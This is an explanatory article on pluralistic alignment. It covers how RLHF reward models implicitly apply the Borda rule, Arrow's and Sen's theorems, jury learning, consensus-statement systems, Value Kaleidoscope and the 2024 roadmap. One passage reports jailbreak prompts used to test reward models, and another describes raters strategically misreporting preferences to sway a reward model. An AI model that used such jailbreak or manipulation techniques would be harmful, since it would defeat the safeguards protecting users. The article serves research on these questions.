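# Pluralistic alignment: the 2024 framework, its workshops and its relation to social choice theory

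## Training on human ratings, and how votes are combined

Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is an approach based on the view that there is no single set of values to align a system with. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defines it as designing systems to accommodate the varied and sometimes conflicting values of cultures, communities and individuals, instead of picking a universal set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this: present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

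The difficulty arises because developers offer large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to nearly everyone for nearly every task. One model may have to answer both a landlord and a tenant on rent control, or both a Catholic and an atheist on euthanasia, and if it has one settled answer, it sides with the same party every time. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue that alignment can no longer mean optimising a single, unified set of values, but they criticise current pluralistic work for seldom explaining how values are organised and contested in practice.

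How far this counts against existing systems depends on how developers train them, and most of the argument concerns one method.

### Comparisons, scores and a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed it for tasks that people can recognise but not easily specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough for the backflip and similar feats. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate,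 which gave it a reasonable starting point. After that, the method has three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine responses to the same prompt, asked them to rank the responses, and split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

Step two is to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. Raters supply no scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical choice and as an approximation that often works well. Write $r(y)$ for the score of response $y$. The chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

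$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. To find the scores, the developer adds up a penalty, the logistic loss, over all recorded comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response that the rater chose and $y^-$ the one that the rater passed over:

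$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\Big).$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to make the sum as small as possible. For a single pair on which 55 of 100 raters chose the same response, the sum is smallest when that response scores 0.20 higher, since $\sigma(0.20)$ is 0.55.

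In step three the developer trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

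Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ gives the probability of each response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the same for the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Without the KL penalty, training would favour responses that the reward model overrates. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If training reaches the optimum, the new probability of a response $y$ is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$.

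Under that last expression, a narrow majority among raters can become near-uniformity in the model. If the starting model gives two responses equally often, and 55 of 100 raters prefer one of them, so that its score is 0.20 higher, the trained model gives that response 55 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88 per cent with $\beta = 10$ and 98 per cent with $\beta = 20$.

The method worked very well by the raters' own judgment. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time, and even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

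### One scale for every rater

Christiano and colleagues explained the Bradley–Terry model using chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes each player's ability in that setting as fixed and the games as subject to chance. By analogy, a language model's response has a fixed quality that raters perceive unreliably, and a split among raters is like a strong player's occasional loss.

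A split among raters can have two different causes. In one group of 100 raters, everyone might lean slightly towards the same response and choose it 55 times out of 100 if asked repeatedly. In another, 55 raters could choose it every time and 45 never. If each rater is asked only once, the two groups produce roughly the same data, and the reward model gives the response the same lead of 0.20. That lead fairly summarizes the preferences of the first group but doesn't describe any rater in the second.

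Treating disagreement between raters as error is plausible for a backflip, since everyone is judging the same thing. Christiano and colleagues went further and assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however clear the case. If a rater declared two clips incomparable, the researchers left the pair out of the data.

Language is a harder case, and the InstructGPT figures do not settle whether raters share a standard and sometimes err, or hold different standards. The roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, whose ratings were not used in training, agreed among themselves 77.3 per cent of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. These figures suggest a shared standard with some error, but some of the agreement was by design,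 because OpenAI had chosen its main raters partly for how well they agreed with its researchers and had given them detailed instructions. To save money, it also had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so any disagreement over those, whether from error or different standards, would have gone unrecorded.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a particular group of people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed the researchers' instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences, and doubted whether the average rater was the right target when raters disagree. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggested that the views of raters from that group might deserve more weight. They also suggested models that could be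 conditioned on a chosen group's preferences.

Sorensen and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that a method that fits the average preference treats meaningful human variation as noise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that people often describe such averaging as democratic, although it smooths over legitimate differences between individuals and groups. It grants that feedback methods could in principle preserve disagreement, so its criticism applies to prevailing practice. A more technical worry would remain even if all raters shared the same values. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a reward model that covers many kinds of query to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

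When raters hold conflicting views, fitting a score both estimates a quantity and decides whose view prevails and by how much. Halpern and colleagues call this preference aggregation. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the point about machine learning generally: a loss function acts as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral. Social choice theory studies such rules.

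### A hundred residents and the city centre

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the eighteenth century, and it grew rapidly in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

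A city asks 100 residents what to do about cars in the centre. It could ban them (A), charge a fee (B) or change nothing (C). The residents rank the options as follows:

- 45 rank the ban first, then the fee, then no change (A, B, C);
- 30 rank no change first, then the fee, then the ban (C, B, A);
- 25 rank the fee first, then no change, then the ban (B, C, A).

If the city counts only first choices, the ban wins with 45 votes, ahead of no change with 30 and the fee with 25, even though the other 55 residents, a majority, put the ban last.

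Condorcet proposed comparing the options two at a time. The fee beats the ban by 55 to 45, because everyone who ranks no change or the fee first prefers the fee to the ban. It also beats no change, by 70 to 30. The fee is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, even though it has the fewest first choices. No change beats the ban by 55 to 45, so pairwise majorities give the order B, C, A, with the ban last despite having the most first choices.

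Borda looked at the size of the victories as well as their number. The Borda rule ranks options by their average share of the votes in pairwise comparisons with the others:

| Option | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a fee (B) | 0.55 | – | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Ban cars (A) | – | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Change nothing (C) | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | 0.425 |

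The more familiar version, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, gives the same order: 125 points for the fee, 90 for the ban and 85 for no change. Condorcet and Borda produce the same winner, but Borda places the ban above no change, although 55 of the 100 residents prefer no change to the ban. The ban loses narrowly to both other options, while no change narrowly beats the ban but loses so heavily to the fee that its total falls below the ban's.

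The two approaches can also disagree about the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate wins all three of her head-to-head contests. The Borda rule instead elects a rival she beat by 11 to 10, because that rival won another contest by 21 to 0. Condorcet and Borda began the dispute over which of the two should win, and it remains open.

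Suppose the three options are an assistant's possible answers to the city's question, and the residents are its raters. The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce their votes. A vote of 55 to 45 for the fee over the ban implies a score lead of 0.20, and 70 to 30 for the fee over no change implies a lead of 0.85. The ban should therefore lead the no-change option by 0.65 and win about 66 votes in 100, but it wins only 45. No three scores fit all three results, so minimizing the logistic loss produces a compromise. If every pair comes up equally often, the best scores put the fee 0.48 above the ban and the no-change option 0.07 below the ban, which predicts that the ban beats no change by 52 to 48. These scores rank the options in the same order as Borda scores do. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that, with unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model always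 ranks responses by their Borda scores.

### Axioms and Arrow's theorem

Arrow began with properties that one might want a voting rule to have and asked which rules have them, rather than trying rules on examples to see whether the results look wrong. Social choice theorists call such a property an axiom, though it need not be self-evident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that Arrow himself regarded his axioms as value judgements, and a person may reasonably reject one of them.

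Unanimity, also called Pareto efficiency, is the least contentious axiom. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. The 100 residents don't all agree on any pair of the existing options, but suppose the city added a fourth, a fee twice as high, and they all ranked it below the ordinary fee. A rule that placed the higher fee above the ordinary one would violate unanimity. The Borda rule and pairwise majority voting both satisfy the axiom.

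Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more demanding. It requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two against each other. The Borda rule fails it. Suppose six of the 45 residents who favour a ban swap their second and third choices, so that they now rank A, C, B. Nobody has changed how they rank the ban against no change, so that vote is still 55 to 45 for no change. But no change now gets 36 votes against the fee instead of 30, which raises its Borda score from 0.425 to 0.455 and moves it ahead of the ban, which stays at 0.45.

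Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence by construction, but Condorcet discovered that it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose that a third of the residents ranked the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each by two to one. Scores cannot represent this cycle either, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* lists this among the known limits of the Bradley–Terry model.

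Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet five conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule handles every possible combination of rankings, always returns an order without cycles, respects unanimity, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

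Some theorists conclude that the will of the people is an illusion, and others that Arrow asked for too much. Much of the controversy has been about his independence condition. Another response is to collect more than rankings. Arrow's rules take into account that a resident prefers the fee to the ban, but not how strongly. He deliberately excluded strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Sen later extended the framework to cover cases in which comparing people's utilities does make sense. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons still lacks this information, even though its scores look like measurements of strength. The fee's lead of 0.85 over no change comes from a vote of 70 to 30, and it would be the same if the 30 cared a great deal and the 70 hardly at all.

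## 2022 and 2023, before the framework

A reward model fitted to comparisons pooled from many people does not record who made each choice. From 2022, some researchers in machine learning and human–computer interaction built systems that did keep this record, or that listed conflicting considerations instead of averaging them. They had little contact with voting theorists, who took up RLHF in late 2023. The theorists compared training on human feedback to an election and asked which rule it uses to pick the winner.

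### A jury for each decision

A website that wants to filter abusive comments usually pays several people to label each comment in a sample, takes the majority's label as the truth and trains a classifier to reproduce it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) objected that this overrules minority groups, including those the comments attack, without anyone deciding that it should. In the dataset they used, five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each of 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers reduced these ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time.

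Jury learning predicts separately how each person would rate a comment. Its model resembles a film recommender, which estimates how much a subscriber will like a film from that subscriber's past ratings and those of similar subscribers. A film recommender can also use other people's ratings of the same film, but most comments a classifier processes have no ratings, so it has to use their text. The model combines a numerical representation of the text with representations of the rater and of the rater's groups, defined by traits such as gender, race and political affiliation.

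The designer then decides who sits on the jury. For a jury of 12, the designer might choose six women and six men, or reserve four seats for gay and transgender raters when a comment concerns those groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as its verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

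On comments outside the training data, jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that was given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals, which is a good reason not to treat a demographic group as having one opinion. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

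Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of the results. The raters behind the standard classifier were 74 per cent White. Compared with that pool, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries instead of the standard classifier changed 13.6 per cent of classifications. Raters disagreed more often about the comments whose classification changed (46.4 per cent of the time) than about the rest (37.2 per cent).

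In voting terms, jury learning changes who votes but mostly keeps the rule for combining votes, since each jury still averages its members' ratings. This gives a lot of power to whoever picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that a designer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame. They recommended that operators publish the jury's composition so that users can challenge it. The simulated jurors also never deliberate, so they cannot persuade one another.

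### Statements that a group can accept

Predicting individual views can also help find a text that people with different opinions will endorse. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system for this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters used these opinions to draft 16 candidate statements. A reward model then estimated how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, given what that member had written. InstructGPT's reward model did not take a person's opinions as input, so it gave a response the same score regardless of who was asking.

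To choose among the candidates, the system needs a welfare function, a formula that combines individuals' utilities into one number to be maximised. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of member $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied members. When $\alpha=0$, the formula gives the ordinary average, the utilitarian choice. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the lowest score in the group, a criterion associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose four people would rate one statement 6, 6, 6 and 1 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average (4.75 against 4.5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4.47 against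 3.83) and the higher minimum (4 against 1).

Such a formula only makes sense if one person's rating of 5 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues assumed this for simplicity, though Arrow had refused to.

Participants agreed more with the chosen statements than with those from the same language model when it was only prompted, in over 70 per cent of comparisons. The advantage over a fine-tuned model without the selection step was smaller but statistically significant. Participants also preferred the best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65 per cent of the time, though members had not been trying to write something everyone could accept. In 40.8 per cent of the rounds where the original question had divided a group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

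The model's statements depended on who was in the group. To test whether they were winning agreement just by being bland and well written, without reflecting anyone's views, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members' agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than that of members whose opinions were included, but their ratings of the statement's quality were not reliably different.

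The choice of welfare function, however, made no reliable difference. Statements chosen to satisfy the least satisfied member did not satisfy that member any better than statements chosen for their average, and the only statistically clear difference was the opposite of the one intended. Bakker and colleagues suspected that statements with a high average tend to suit dissenters too. The training method may also have contributed. The reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so it would have fitted the data equally well with a constant added to all of that person's scores. The constant could change which member appears least satisfied, though not which statement has the highest average.

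### A catalogue of competing values

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) modelled the conflicting reasons people weigh, but not the people themselves. They drew on value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are many values and that they don't all reduce to a single higher one. For example, honesty counts against lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being counts in favour. Two people who weigh these values differently can reach opposite decisions, and both decisions may be defensible.

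Their dataset, ValuePrism, covers 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of Delphi, an earlier system that made moral judgements. For each situation, OpenAI's GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, explained them, and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on the context. This produced about 218,000 entries. The researchers used the dataset to train Kaleido, a set of much smaller open models that can generate such considerations, estimate their relevance, label each in the same way and explain why. The system generates 100 candidates and drops those that are irrelevant or repetitive.

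Crowdworkers compared the resulting lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations and preferred those of the largest Kaleido model 58.3 per cent of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for longer lists, since one mid-sized model won 58.0 per cent of comparisons when set to produce about 11 items per situation, but only 39.0 per cent when set to produce five. When Kaleido's considerations conflicted, other datasets were more likely to mark the situation as ambiguous or controversial, although the researchers had not trained Kaleido to predict this. In 20 extreme situations written by the researchers, the system produced no reasons in favour of the clearly bad actions and none against the clearly good ones.

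It is harder to establish whose values the catalogue contains. In quality checks, all three annotators approved 91 per cent of the entries they saw, and crowdworkers who could add missing considerations did so only 0.35 per cent of the time. A further study with 613 people from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between demographic groups, but the participants all lived in the United States and were reacting to a list that GPT-4 had already written. It is easier to approve a value on a list than to notice that one is missing. Sorensen and colleagues warned that the entries might reflect the values of majority groups. Kaleido's relevance scores also correlated only weakly, between 0.25 and 0.31, with the share of people who thought a value relevant.

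*Value Kaleidoscope* cites jury learning as a precedent for modelling disagreement, and also cites the first comparisons of language models' answers with opinion surveys. Taylor Sorensen, lead author of *Value Kaleidoscope*, and Mitchell Gordon, lead author of *Jury Learning*, were co-authors of the 2024 roadmap.

### Arrow and Sen applied to RLHF

None of these projects examined whether conflicting feedback can be combined fairly. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (October 2023) argued that in an important sense it cannot. He assumed that a developer had already found representative raters, and asked whether those raters could then align a model democratically with everyone.

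Mishra's argument assumes that each rater can rank all the model's possible outputs consistently, and that some rule combines these rankings into a collective preference, which the developer uses to train the model. Arrow's theorem then implies that no rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions when there are three or more outputs. Mishra points out that the condition against dictators is weak, since a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy it.

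He adds a second theorem, about private matters, which Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Sen thought that if you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. His condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options on which their preference is decisive. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee this and also respect unanimous preferences for every possible combination of preferences.

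Sen's illustration involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Prude has the right to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. Lewd has the same right over his own reading, so Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. Yet both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and unanimity requires society to agree, so each of the three outcomes loses to another.

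Mishra replaces the book with three statements about whether a political party is fascist, but the rankings he gives his two raters do not produce a conflict. Both raters put the neutral statement above the claim that the party is fascist, and the second rater's right then makes the claim that it is not fascist the outcome. Sen's theorem does not depend on this example, but readers who use it to follow the argument will be puzzled.

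Mishra concluded from the two theorems that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that any model trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". He recommended that developers disclose the voting rule they apply to raters' feedback and build models for particular groups of users instead of one model for all.

The recommendations are reasonable, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. Both theorems imply that any rule will fail for some combination of preferences, but a developer's population may not have that combination. For example, pairwise majority voting works for the 100 residents voting on cars in the city centre. Their options lie on a line from a ban through a fee to no change, and nobody ranks the fee last. Duncan Black showed that majorities cannot form a cycle when preferences fit a line in this way.

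Even where cycles occur, a developer can give up one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. A developer who uses the Borda rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives but still counts every rater equally. Mishra is right that no unique democratic rule exists, but this is because several are defensible, and two developers could choose differently without either being wrong.

Sen's theorem applies less readily to chat assistants than Arrow's does. In Sen's example, the conflict arises because Prude and Lewd each care what the other reads. An assistant talks to users separately, so if they care only about their own answers, it can respect their private preferences by answering them differently. The theorem is more relevant if users also object to what the assistant tells other people, as many do on political subjects.

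The argument also omits how a reward model combines comparisons, so a developer cannot use it to determine which of Arrow's conditions existing practice violates.

### Hidden context and the Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) answered that question two months later in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They started from hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, a passing mood or a mistake. It also includes the instruction the rater was following, if some raters were judging helpfulness and others harmlessness.

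They imagine an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information could decide whether they can afford to go. A reward model whose only inputs are questions and answers will learn to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant.

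To say exactly what a reward model learns in such cases, they assumed unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each response any score at all. Let $p(y,c)$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $c$ in which raters choose $y$, whatever their hidden reasons. With $m$ responses, the Borda score of $y$ is

$$B(y)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{c\neq y}p(y,c).$$

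The theorem is that the fitted reward model ranks responses in exactly this order: $r(y)>r(y')$ if and only if $B(y)>B(y')$.

The proof begins with the point at which the logistic loss is smallest. There, a slight change to any one score makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c\neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(c)\big)-p(y,c)\Big]=0.$$

The first term in the bracket is the vote share that the reward model predicts for $y$ against $c$, and the second is the share that $y$ actually gets. The model can be wrong about each contest as long as its errors cancel out. In the city's vote, the fitted scores predict that the fee gets 62 votes against the ban and 63 against no change. It actually gets 55 and 70, and both pairs add up to 125.

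Siththaranjan and colleagues finish the proof by contradiction, but there is a more direct route. Move the real vote shares to the other side and add one half to both sides. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, this amounts to including a contest between $y$ and itself, and the condition becomes

$$S\big(r(y)\big)=\tfrac12+(m-1)\,B(y),\qquad\text{where}\quad S(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma\big(t-r(c)\big)$$

and the sum now runs over all responses, including $y$. The function $S$ is the same for every response, and it always increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and a response with a higher reward must have a higher Borda score.

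A response that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits slightly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for large scores, which puts a term $\lambda r(y)$ on the left-hand side. That side still increases with $r(y)$, so the result holds.

The assumption about pairs matters more. If raters see some pairs more often than others, those pairs count for more, $S$ differs between responses and the ranking can depart from Borda's. A real reward model also has few comparisons for any one prompt and has to generalise from others. The theorem therefore describes the ranking the method should produce under ideal conditions, and a particular trained model may fall short of it. The link to Borda count was not entirely new either. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results in 2014, which did not consider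 hidden context.

### What follows from using Borda's rule

Whether it is a good thing for RLHF to follow Borda depends on why raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average utility. This covers the case where raters share a standard and sometimes misapply it. Once they hold different standards, the ranking can go wrong even when majorities and average utility agree, as in an example adapted here to 100 raters:

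| Raters | Utility of response 1 | Utility of response 2 | Utility of response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Response 1 has by far the highest average and is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by 60 votes to 40. But response 2 beats response 3 by 90 to 10, which raises its Borda score to 0.65. Response 1 scores 0.60, so the reward model ranks response 2 first.

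Raters in the same example might have a reason to lie. This is a known weakness of the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it carries over to RLHF. If 11 of the 60 raters who favour response 1 claim to prefer response 3 to response 2, response 2 beats response 3 by only 79 to 21. Response 2's Borda score then falls to 0.595, and response 1 comes first. Raters would need to know roughly how others vote to do this, and few are likely to, though an organised group with a stake in a model's answers might.

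A different rule would not recover average utility, because comparisons do not record how strongly raters feel. The vote is 50–50 whether half the raters gain 3 units from a response and half lose 1, or half gain 1 and half lose 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not present average utility as the obvious ideal, since it could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

A developer can, however, use a rule other than Borda's if a model learns to predict the vote share for each pair of responses instead of placing every response on a single scale. The developer can then apply any rule that depends only on those shares, such as Copeland's rule, which compares how many pairwise contests each response wins and loses. Plurality voting cannot be used this way because pairwise shares do not show how many raters put a response first.

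The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested keeps the scores but gives each response a range of them. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ signals that something outside the data is affecting how raters judge the response.

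They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. Using a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, they measured how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. For standard reward models, the rate was 3.7 per cent after training only on harmlessness, 52.4 per cent after training only on helpfulness and 25.1 per cent after training on both. The best version of the new method, also trained on both, lowered the rate to 13.4 per cent when the researchers ranked each response by the bottom of its range of scores. It picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

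The experiment made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data. Most of the harmlessness comparisons had used prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompt indicated which standard applied. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They tested only reward models and did not train an assistant with them.

### Berkeley, December 2023

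In the same month, people from both fields met at the University of California, Berkeley, for a workshop called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, which ran from 6 to 8 December. Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised it. Its web page lists 27 people, including the social choice theorists William Zwicker and Marcus Pivato, the AI researchers Anca Dragan and Nathan Lambert, Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and MH Tessler, who had worked on DeepMind's consensus statements. The list does not include Mishra, the three researchers who proved the Borda theorem, or the lead authors of *Jury Learning* and *Value Kaleidoscope*.

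Conitzer (2024) drew on the Berkeley discussions in a talk the following month about which people should supply the feedback or principles that shape a model, and how to weigh them against each other when they conflict. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), a position paper that also drew on the discussions, argues for using social choice theory to handle conflicting human feedback. The organisers turned the meeting into a series. In *Save the date 19+20 October*, Heitzig (2024) reported about 40 registered participants on the eve of the next meeting, in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024.

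## February 2024, three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Two months after the Berkeley meeting, twelve researchers put *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* online. Ten of them, including Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, worked at the University of Washington. In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the roadmap as a position paper, a paper that argues for a view. Earlier systems had each dealt with disagreement differently. Sorensen and colleagues gave three testable definitions of what would make any model pluralistic. They left open whose values a model should serve and argued only that developers should be clear about it.

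### Reasons for wanting pluralism

Some of their reasons are practical. Users want to adapt an assistant to their own purposes, and a developer who allows this needs to know which values the assistant can take on and how well. Developers who train towards a single averaged preference learn little about which users and aims a general system serves badly. A system that models differences between people may also be easier to interpret, because its operators can trace a decision to the views behind it.

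Other reasons are moral. Many modern societies treat accepting competing values as a value in itself, and Sorensen and colleagues cite Alexis de Tocqueville, Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls among its defenders. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) had already used Rawls's observation that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value. It argued that building AI on one moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on everyone who rejects it. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

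Each reason gets only a few sentences, and they don't all support the same behaviour. Customisation calls for a model that changes its view on request, rather than one that presents several views together to help people deliberate. The claim that AI should reflect human diversity is the easiest to challenge, because that diversity includes values few developers would want to spread.

### All the reasonable answers

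Political scientists use the term Overton window for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any query. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions from above, for example for safety. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every pair of a query $x$ and a reasonable answer $y$ to it, the Overton window of the query is

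$$W(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in\mathcal{R}\,\}.$$

A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in the window $W(x)$, and a single response is Overton-pluralistic if it combines them all. A model $\mathcal{M}$ is Overton-pluralistic if $\mathcal{M}(x)=W(x)$. A model therefore fails if it leaves out a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one.

If asked what the city should do about cars in the centre, such a model would present the ban, the fee and no change together. A reply that recommended only the fee would fail, even if the fee were a good compromise. A reply that presented all three would also fail if it added an unreasonable option, such as slashing the tyres of parked cars.

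Under both definitions, a false answer can qualify if enough people believe it. An answer counts as reasonable if evidence supports it or if many people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues introduce reasonable answers for queries that have no established correct answer, which should keep widespread mistakes about vaccines out of the window, but the formula for $W(x)$ does not include that condition. An answer can also count as correct through agreement alone, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would qualify. The definitions suit questions of policy and personal advice better than questions of fact.

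To find the window, researchers could survey a population, group the answers by meaning, and narrow the groups down with a further poll or a minimum level of support. They would then extract the answers from a model's response and compare them with this list. Alternatively, they could list the unreasonable answers and check whether the response contains any, using a program that tests whether one text implies another. An answer that nobody foresaw counts as an error under the first method but not under the second.

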